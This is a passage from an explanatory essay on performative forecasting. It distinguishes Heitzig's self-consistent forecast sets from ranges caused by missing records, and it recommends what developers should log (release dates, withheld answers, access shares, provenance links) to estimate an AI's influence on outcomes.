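Heitzig's sets have a different cause from the worst-case ranges for missing baseline outcomes. The startup's range is 10% to 90% because each of several forecasts would come true if the AI gave it. The range would remain even if the AI knew exactly how investors would respond, so more records wouldn't narrow it. A range that results from missing records may contain only one true value, which better records could reveal. If the AI's answer can't affect an event, Heitzig's set shrinks to a single number, but poor records could still leave a wide range.

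Both problems can occur together. Suppose the developer knows that the companies' baseline is 6 but knows only that forecasts add between 50% and 60% of their value to profits. The self-consistent forecast is then between 4.2/0.5 = 8.4 and 4.2/0.4 = 10.5, and Heitzig's interval starts at 6 and ends between those two figures. A developer who reported only "6 to 10.5" would hide that a better estimate of the response could lower the upper end. Reporting the uncertainty about the response separately would be clearer.

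### Which records are worth keeping?

Dates are probably the easiest useful addition to a tag. The developer should record when the AI released each answer and when each event's outcome was settled. In the example with 800 untagged events, suppose 200 were settled before the AI released any answers. The AI can't have influenced those, so the model can use them as evidence of the baseline. The chance that the AI influenced any given one of the other 600 rises to 300/600, or 50%.

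The date of a document isn't enough to tell whether an AI's forecast could have affected the outcome the document reports. If a student leaves school in March, the AI releases its forecast in April and the district reports the result in June, the forecast can't have affected the outcome, but you couldn't tell that from a record with only the June date.

Developers should also keep each answer they withhold, along with the reason for withholding it and the probability that it would be withheld. Without this record, a withheld answer looks the same as a question that nobody asked. The reason matters because the 2026 Scientist AI scheme withholds answers that seem dangerous. The events those answers concern may already differ from other events, so only answers withheld at random provide a fair comparison.

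For a gradual release, the developer needs to know what share of schools or people had access at each date. Consultation tags can't replace these figures, because some people with access won't use the AI and some uses won't appear in the log. The developer should also record when a competing AI became available, since people counted as having "no access" may then be using that one.

If a state agency's summary came from an AI answer, a link to that answer would help the model avoid counting later reports based on the summary as separate evidence. The link would also raise the model's estimate of the probability that the answer influenced people who read those reports. The record should distinguish documents traced to a non-AI source from those whose origin nobody has checked.

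The tag needs a similar distinction, which a developer could make by replacing "yes" and "no" with "consulted", "settled before release" and "unknown". Most events now tagged "no" would become "unknown", and the model could then estimate the probability of influence from the other details in the record.
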